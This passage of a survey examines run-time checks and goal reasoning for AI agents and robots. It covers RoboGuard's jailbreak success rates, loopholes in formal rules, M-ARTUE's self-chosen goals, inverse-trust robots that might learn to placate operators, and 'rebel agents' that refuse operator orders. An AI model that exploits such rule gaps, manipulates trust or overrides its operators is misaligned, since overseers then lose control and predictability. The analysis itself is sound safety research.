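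Even with perfect conformance, between a quarter and a third of the tasks failed, and an agent that refused every request would also score 100% on conformance. The rules cover only tool calls, so they don't prevent the agent from giving a customer false information in a message.

The score also depends on whether the formal rules match the policy they came from, and in two examples from Kamath and colleagues' paper they do not. The written policy lets a customer identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode. The printed rule accepts only an email lookup, so it is too strict. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed rule checks only that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not that the card belongs to the customer. An agent that sent the refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore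 satisfy this rule. Other checks in the retailer's software might catch the error, but it would not show up in Agent-C's score.

Agent-C can look up in a database who placed an order, whereas a robot has to infer from its sensors whether a room is empty. Even a correct answer can become false before the robot enters. A rule that requires the robot to scan a room before entering therefore gives weaker protection than one that requires a customer to log in before viewing an order.

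### The step from language to logic

RoboGuard's logical check comes with a theorem that the plan it returns satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the language model proposes. But another language model wrote those constraints, and no theorem shows that they express the designers' rules. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the writing of the constraints, which in some trials required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

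One of their experiments shows how much depends on this translation. They varied only how the model wrote the constraints; the logical check stayed the same, and the theorem held throughout. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step, 12.8% when it wrote the constraints directly, and 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

Some translation errors are hard to notice even when reading the formula. RoboGuard's propositions refer to the robot's commands, not to its position. The constraint □¬goto(construction_area) forbids any command that names the construction area as its destination. But the goto command computes its own route, so the robot might drive through the construction area on its way to the storeroom. Inspect commands also move the robot, so the model has to forbid inspecting anything in the construction area too.

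Rules about blocking a place have a similar problem. RoboGuard's instructions to the model suggest a constraint of this form:

□(goto(exit) → ◇¬goto(exit))

The formula is meant to require a robot that drives to an exit to move away later. However, a plan to drive to the exit and then send the user an answer satisfies the formula even though the robot stays in the doorway, because sending an answer is not a goto command. A proposition such as "the robot is at the exit", which the software works out from the planned route, would avoid this mistake.

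The planner and the model that writes the constraints can also make the same mistake. In the tests, both were GPT-4o and relied on the same map. If the robot's object detector misses a person, the planner may send the robot towards them, and the constraints will not forbid it. EO-1 had a similar weakness, because the team generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model.

One response is to remove the language model from the check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this with ContrAgent, a system for software agents. Every proposition in its rules is a fixed test, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. The same record of events therefore always gives the same verdict. Each rule also separates what the agent must do from what it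 may assume about its environment, so when a check fails, it is clear whether the agent or an assumption about the environment was at fault.

Fixed tests have a limited vocabulary. A test can detect the word "hammer" in a request, but not whether somebody intends to use the hammer as a weapon. Designers therefore have to foresee the dangerous cases and describe them in terms the tests can recognise. If ContrAgent supervised a robot, checking a proposition such as "there is a person in the room" would still depend on software that interprets images.

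Designers can at least measure translation errors separately, by having people write down the constraints that each of several hundred maps requires and comparing these with the model's output. This would count missing constraints as well as unnecessary ones, which RoboGuard's ten safe tasks would mostly not reveal. The result would be an error rate for the tested maps, not a proof. Fisher and colleagues propose the same split for agent programs, with proof for the decisions and testing for perception, but here the tests also have to cover the rules themselves.

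### Sub-goals that an agent may adopt by itself

Costantini's rule makes an agent drop goals that lack approval. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes conditions under which a personal software assistant could adopt a small goal of its own without asking. It is a position paper with definitions and a design but no implementation or experiments.

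In Yang's design, an agent's goals form five layers: a fixed safety constitution, the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an objective for improving itself, and its current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but never override it. When the owner has set no new goal, the agent may adopt a sub-goal that meets all of the following conditions:

- It stays within the agent's existing goals.
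- It adds no permissions.
- It has a measurable test of success.
- It has a limit on time or budget.
- The agent can undo it.

The owner must approve any change to the agent's mission, privacy policy or level of autonomy. The agent does not control the permissions, budgets or tests, and the system refuses an action if a policy is missing.

The table applies the conditions to two sub-goals that a warehouse robot might set itself while idle.

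| Condition | Rescan an aisle whose map is out of date | Straighten a leaning stack of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Within existing goals | Yes | Probably |
| No new permissions | Yes, it may already drive there | Yes, it may already move boxes |
| Measurable | The new map matches the scan | The stack is upright |
| Limited | Ten minutes | Ten minutes |
| Reversible | Yes, it can restore the old map | Not if a box falls and breaks |

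Software can check permissions and budgets exactly, by comparing two lists or running a timer. Reversibility is harder for a robot, which can't restore a broken box the way an assistant can restore the previous version of a file. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions couldn't be reversed. A designer might reasonably limit the goals a robot sets itself to looking and mapping, much as EO-1 could only add further observations.

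The ban on new permissions does not restrict how the agent uses the permissions it already has. For example, a robot that may drive anywhere in a building needs no new permission to park in front of a fire exit. The requirement to stay within existing goals is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest condition to check. Yang defines an agent's scope by the subjects, kinds of task and risks it may handle, but something has to decide which kind of task a new sub-goal is. If a language model decides, the exact checks again depend on a judgement that has not been proved correct.

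*Synergetic Autonomous Intelligence* (Li, 2026) lists a safety theorem for agents that form their own goals, limited to finite cases and explicit assumptions. A theorem like this could show that an agent follows conditions such as Yang's once it has classified a sub-goal correctly. Experiments would be needed to measure how often a real agent classifies sub-goals correctly, and Yang's paper contains none.

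## The Autonomous Squad Member: what operators need to know about a change of goal

Yang's conditions apply to an agent that sets itself small goals when its owner has given it nothing else to do. A robot that works beside soldiers may have to change its goal within seconds mid-mission, and the people around it have to deal with the change whether or not they expected it.

The Autonomous Squad Member, a project of Aha's group and its partners, is a program that controls a simulated ground vehicle accompanying a squad on reconnaissance. The program infers the soldiers' goals from what they do and say, and adjusts the vehicle's goal to match. If soldiers on patrol begin to retreat, the program infers that they have noticed a threat the vehicle's sensors missed, and makes the vehicle retreat too.

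An operator could learn this rule in a minute but would find it much harder to predict when the robot will apply it, because that depends on what the robot has inferred about other people.

### From overheard speech to a new goal

Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe a cycle of five steps:

- A language interpreter parses overheard speech. For example, it turns "Man down" into the statement that somebody on the robot's team is injured.
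- An explanation generator looks for events and actions that would account for what the robot has observed and heard.
- A plan recogniser compares the soldiers' inferred actions with a library of known plans, each stored with its goal, and picks the closest match.
- A goal selector chooses the robot's goal on the basis of the soldiers' goals.
- A planner works out how to achieve it.

This design spares soldiers from entering commands under fire, but a mistake at one step can cause mistakes in all the later ones.

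In the group's scripted demonstration, three soldiers were investigating a route when a sniper fired and one of them shouted "Man down". The explanation generator produced two possible explanations, that an unknown person had just been shot or that somebody had been injured earlier and the soldier was only now mentioning it. Two of the soldiers had by then changed their goal to responding to the sniper, but the plan recogniser identified the new goal only after further observations, including one soldier taking up a defensive position.

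The 2015 version kept the robot's own goal fixed, so the demonstration tested whether the program could recognise a change of goal, not whether it would respond well. Gillespie and colleagues planned to start the goal selector with rules from a military expert rather than learned rules, because learning could introduce errors and a robot that switched to the wrong goal might harm the squad's mission.

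Such rules could be quite easy to read. If each of three soldiers can have one of four goals, there are 4³ = 64 combinations, and an expert could write down the robot's response to every one. The group also considered a selector that uses changes in the soldiers' goals. For instance, if a scout adopts a goal reserved for squad leaders, something has probably happened to the leader, and the robot could inform central command. But a selector that uses the last three combinations has 64³ = 262,144 possible inputs, far too many for an operator to memorise.

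### A correct change that surprises the squad

Even with the 64-line table, a soldier doesn't know which line the robot is using. Suppose two soldiers at the front notice a threat and start to retreat. A third is walking behind the robot and has noticed nothing.

| Seconds | What the two soldiers in front are doing | Goal the robot has inferred for them | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patrolling | Patrol | Follows them |
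| 5 | Starting to retreat | Patrol | Continues forward |
| 12 | Retreating | Retreat | Stops and reverses |

The robot chose the right goal, but it drove towards the threat for seven seconds and then reversed towards a soldier who had no reason to expect it. A run-time monitor could stop it from hitting the soldier, but the soldier still wouldn't know why it had turned back.

The third soldier might also assume that the robot has detected a threat with its own sensors, when it is only copying the others. If the first two had gone back to fetch equipment and the plan recogniser mistook this for a retreat, the robot's movement would seem to confirm a threat that doesn't exist. The third soldier might then retreat as well, which the plan recogniser would treat as further evidence of a retreat. A short message such as "following the two in front" would help prevent this.

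A model checker could verify that the robot adopts the goal of retreating only when it believes the squad is retreating. This property would hold throughout the example, even with the false alarm, but nobody could use it to tell when the robot is about to retreat.

### Choosing goals by motivators

In other designs, the robot's choice of goal depends on internal quantities. Aha's group built ARTUE, an agent that used hand-written rules to formulate goals and so could respond only to situations its designers had foreseen. The group then extended it into M-ARTUE, which scores goals by three "motivators" that apply to any mission.

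- The social motivator favours goals that operators or teammates have given the robot. Its urgency grows as time passes without the robot achieving any of the operator's goals.
- The opportunity motivator favours saving resources and keeping options open. Its urgency grows as the robot uses up resources and has fewer actions available.
- The exploration motivator favours situations the robot has not been in before. Its urgency starts high and falls with time.

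For each goal *g*, the planner predicts the sequence of states *X* that the robot would pass through. Each motivator *m* has an urgency *u* in the current state *s*, and gives the plan a fitness *f*, which measures how well it serves that motivator. The goal's score is the sum over all the motivators:

score(*g*) = Σₘ *u*ₘ(*s*) × *f*ₘ(*X*)

M-ARTUE pursues the goal with the highest score.

Suppose an operator has asked a robot to deliver batteries, and the robot has given itself the goal of mapping a ravine. The plans have the following made-up fitness values.

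| Goal | Social fitness | Opportunity fitness | Exploration fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the batteries (operator's goal) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Map the ravine (robot's own goal) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, these values and the opportunity motivator's urgency of 0.5 stay constant. Social urgency starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 a minute, while exploration urgency starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.01 a minute.

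| Minutes | Social urgency | Exploration urgency | Score for delivery | Score for mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The robot maps the ravine for about 22 minutes and then leaves to deliver the batteries. Nothing outside the robot prompts the switch, so an operator who watches only its surroundings cannot predict it.

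The timing of the switch also depends on the robot's history. Suppose the robot sends the operator a requested photograph after 15 minutes, and this success returns its social urgency to 0.2. It will then switch after about 32 minutes. An operator who checks on the robot at minute 25 has to know about the photograph and its effect on the urgency to work out which goal the robot is pursuing.

A designer could still guarantee that the delivery won't wait forever. In this example, delivery leads mapping by

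0.8 × social urgency − 0.1 × opportunity urgency − 0.8 × exploration urgency

If the last two urgencies can never exceed 1, they can reduce the lead by at most 0.9. The robot therefore chooses delivery whenever social urgency is above 1.125, which happens after about 46 minutes if it achieves no other operator goal during that time. If the designer also capped social urgency at 1, this guarantee would no longer hold, because high values for the other two could keep mapping ahead of delivery. The 46-minute limit is the longest the batteries might have to wait under that condition, not a prediction of when the robot will switch. It would need recalculating for any other pair of goals.

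The group tested M-ARTUE in a simulated Mars landscape with hazards, where it had to get up to three rovers to their destinations within a fixed number of actions. At three levels of difficulty, it performed about as well as ARTUE without needing mission-specific rules for choosing goals. This saves engineers work, but the test did not measure whether anyone could predict the rovers' choices.

### What the display shows

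To make the squad robot easier to follow, the group added an interface that uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next. The model divides the information into three levels. The last column applies them to the battery robot at minute 15, before it sends any photograph.

| Level | Information | Example |
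|---|---|---|
| Status | The robot's location, state, goals and plans | Mapping the ravine |
| Reasons | What led it to choose its current task | Exploration currently outweighs the waiting delivery |
| Projections | Expected future states and resources | Likely to switch to the delivery in 7 minutes |

Only the projection warns the operator before the robot changes its goal. It is also the least certain of the three, because the photograph would delay the change by ten minutes. The reasons help because an operator who knows that the delivery is becoming more urgent can understand why the projection has changed.

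The squad robot's display uses icons so that operators can read it quickly. It shows the robot's location, goal and current task, and the factors that influenced its choice. These items belong to the first two levels, so they would help an operator understand a retreat once it had begun but not foresee it.

Aha cites a 2017 study by Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, who found that an interface that shows a goal-reasoning agent's models and reasoning can increase an operator's situation awareness and trust. He does not say how many people took part, how large either effect was, or whether the extra information increased the operators' workload.

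The gain in situation awareness is more useful than the gain in trust. More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it, and Aha writes that transparency should let teammates "calibrate" their trust. A more direct test would pause a simulation and ask the operators which goal the robot will pursue next and when it will switch. In some runs the robot should be mistaken, to check whether the display helps operators notice the mistake.

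Another of the group's agents, the Tactical Battle Manager, provides evidence on workload. It flies uncrewed wingmen for a human pilot in simulated air combat. It changes its goal on the pilot's command, but also by itself, for example when a plan is failing or a better target appears. It won 165 of 200 simulated battles and lost 5 against an agent written with the help of former fighter pilots. In a separate comparison, it changed goals about five times as often as a version that reacted only to incoming missiles.

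Fighter pilots then led teams of one to three of these simulated aircraft. They reported that the agent reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. This suggests that people can work with a partner that often changes its goals, at least when they can also give it commands. But these were the pilots' opinions after the fact, and Aha reports no test of whether they could predict what their wingmen would do.

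### Robots that estimate how far people trust them

Aha's group has also studied "inverse trust", in which a robot estimates how much its teammates trust it. The robot cannot observe everything that affects their trust, such as their past experience with other robots, so it relies on its own performance, which earlier research had found to have the greatest influence. From this it estimates whether trust is rising, falling or staying the same. If it concludes that its behaviour seems untrustworthy, it tries a different one.

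Robots adapted successfully in limited simulations, but their goals never changed. The group suggested adding trust as another motivator in M-ARTUE. The robot might then avoid changes of goal that alarm its operator, but the operator would have one more internal quantity to track. The robot could also learn to do whatever maintains trust, even when the mission requires an unpopular change of goal.

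### Approval, records and advance notice

A display helps only if someone is looking at it. Designers can also require the robot to get approval before it changes its goal, keep a record of where each goal came from, or give notice before it acts.

| Method | Benefit to the operator | Cost with a good connection | Cost when the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Can prevent the change | A delay and an interruption | The robot keeps an outdated goal or acts without approval |
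| Record of origins | Can find out why the goal changed | Some storage and reading time | The explanation arrives late |
| Advance notice | Has time to prepare or object | A delay before the change | The robot may wait although nobody received the warning |

Requiring approval gives the operator the most control and makes surprises rare. But if a boat can contact its operator only once an hour, a request made at a random time waits 30 minutes on average, even if the operator answers immediately. For an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks, a strict approval rule effectively bans changing goals. If the robot may proceed after a certain time without an answer, it can react, but the operator no longer has a guaranteed veto.

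Recording where each goal came from, known as goal provenance, doesn't slow the robot down. For each goal, the record could list who or what proposed it, the evidence, the time, and the goal it replaced. After the sniper attack, an entry might read, "take cover; inferred from two soldiers' response to a sniper; replaced 'follow the squad'". If the robot later concludes that the shout referred to an old injury, it can also use the record to find and reconsider every goal that assumed there was a sniper. But a record alone can't prevent a surprise, because people usually read it afterwards.

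Advance notice is a compromise. In the example with the third soldier, a two-second warning before the robot reverses would probably give the soldier enough time to step aside. A spoken warning or a light doesn't need a radio link, though either could reveal the squad's position. The delay could also be dangerous if the robot is under fire, so designers might exempt changes to urgent goals, but people are least likely to expect those changes.

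According to Aha, most goal-reasoning agents follow their operator's commands as long as the operator is available. They consider other goals only in a fully autonomous mode, and even then the operator's intent limits their choices. As a formula, the rule might be:

□(goal_changed → (approved ∨ ¬contact))

The robot may change its goal only if the operator approves or cannot be reached. This is a clear guarantee on goal choice, but it gives the robot the most freedom when nobody can supervise it. An enemy could also trigger that freedom by jamming the radio. The operator could limit this risk by approving a short list of goals before the mission, such as returning to base, and letting the robot choose only from this list after five minutes without contact.

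### When a robot refuses an order

So far, the robot has changed goals when its operator was silent or absent. Aha argues that some robots should also be able to object to an operator's command, or even reject it, while the operator is available. His group calls these robots rebel agents.

The best argument for letting a robot refuse orders is that it may have better information than the operator. Suppose an operator orders it to cross a bridge, and its camera shows that part of the bridge has collapsed. Refusing would save the robot and let it explain the problem and suggest another route. Aha also mentions robots that recognise that someone is in danger, face an ethical dilemma, or give priority to another objective for reasons of social justice. Refusal might also be appropriate when a robot's abilities don't match its task.

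The operator loses some predictability in return. An operator knows which goal an obedient robot will adopt after an order, but a rebel agent's choice depends on information the operator may not have. No rule can remove this uncertainty, because a refusal is most useful when the robot has detected something the operator has missed. Aha accepts that refusing can increase or reduce an operator's trust.

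A rule can limit the grounds for refusal and what the robot does next. For example:

□(refused → (B will_fail ∨ B person_at_risk))

□(refused → ○holding)

The first formula allows the robot to refuse only if it believes that the order will fail or put a person at risk. The second makes it wait in a safe state after refusing. Without the second, a robot with good reason not to cross the bridge could refuse and then pursue some other goal of its own. Holding still isn't always safe, so designers would have to specify a suitable fallback for each setting.

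The two grounds for refusal might need different override rules. If the robot expects to fail, the operator could look at its evidence and repeat the order, perhaps because the mission is worth the risk of losing the robot. If a person is at risk, the designers might require a second human to confirm the order. When the connection is poor, the robot cannot send its evidence, so a refusal that should have started a short discussion may stop the mission for hours.

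Both grounds also depend on the robot's beliefs. A faulty camera could make it refuse to cross a sound bridge during an evacuation, and an enemy who knew the rule could use a dummy to make it believe a person was at risk. Broader grounds make this problem worse because they are harder to test. Engineers can measure how often a robot wrongly concludes that a bridge has collapsed, but it is hard to see how they would test its judgement of social justice.

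### Directive 3000.09 and the limits on weapons

An armed robot that unexpectedly changes its goal could kill someone. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets the department's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Gillespie and colleagues don't describe the squad robot as armed, but the directive would matter for an armed version.

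The directive requires such weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If it cannot reach the operator either, it must end the engagement. Losing contact therefore reduces what the weapon may do, which is the opposite of the rule that lets a robot change its own goals when it cannot reach anyone.

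Once somebody has translated the commander's intentions into a deadline and a boundary on a map, software can check whether a weapon stays within both. But these limits do not determine which target the weapon chooses, so it could switch to one the operator never intended without violating either limit.

The rules may soon change. The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, that is, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Officials were still revising the directive, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays a Washington Post report on UN talks in early September. The 2023 version therefore appears to be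 still in force.

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers that version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest revision to tighten the definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Goal reasoning makes these terms harder to apply, since a weapon could replace the target its operator chose with one it chose itself, which might change its category during a mission.

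International rules may do less to ensure predictability than earlier drafts would have. Adevărul reports that at the September talks, the United States and Russia succeeded in removing a requirement that autonomous weapons function predictably and safely. The negotiators also deleted a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack.
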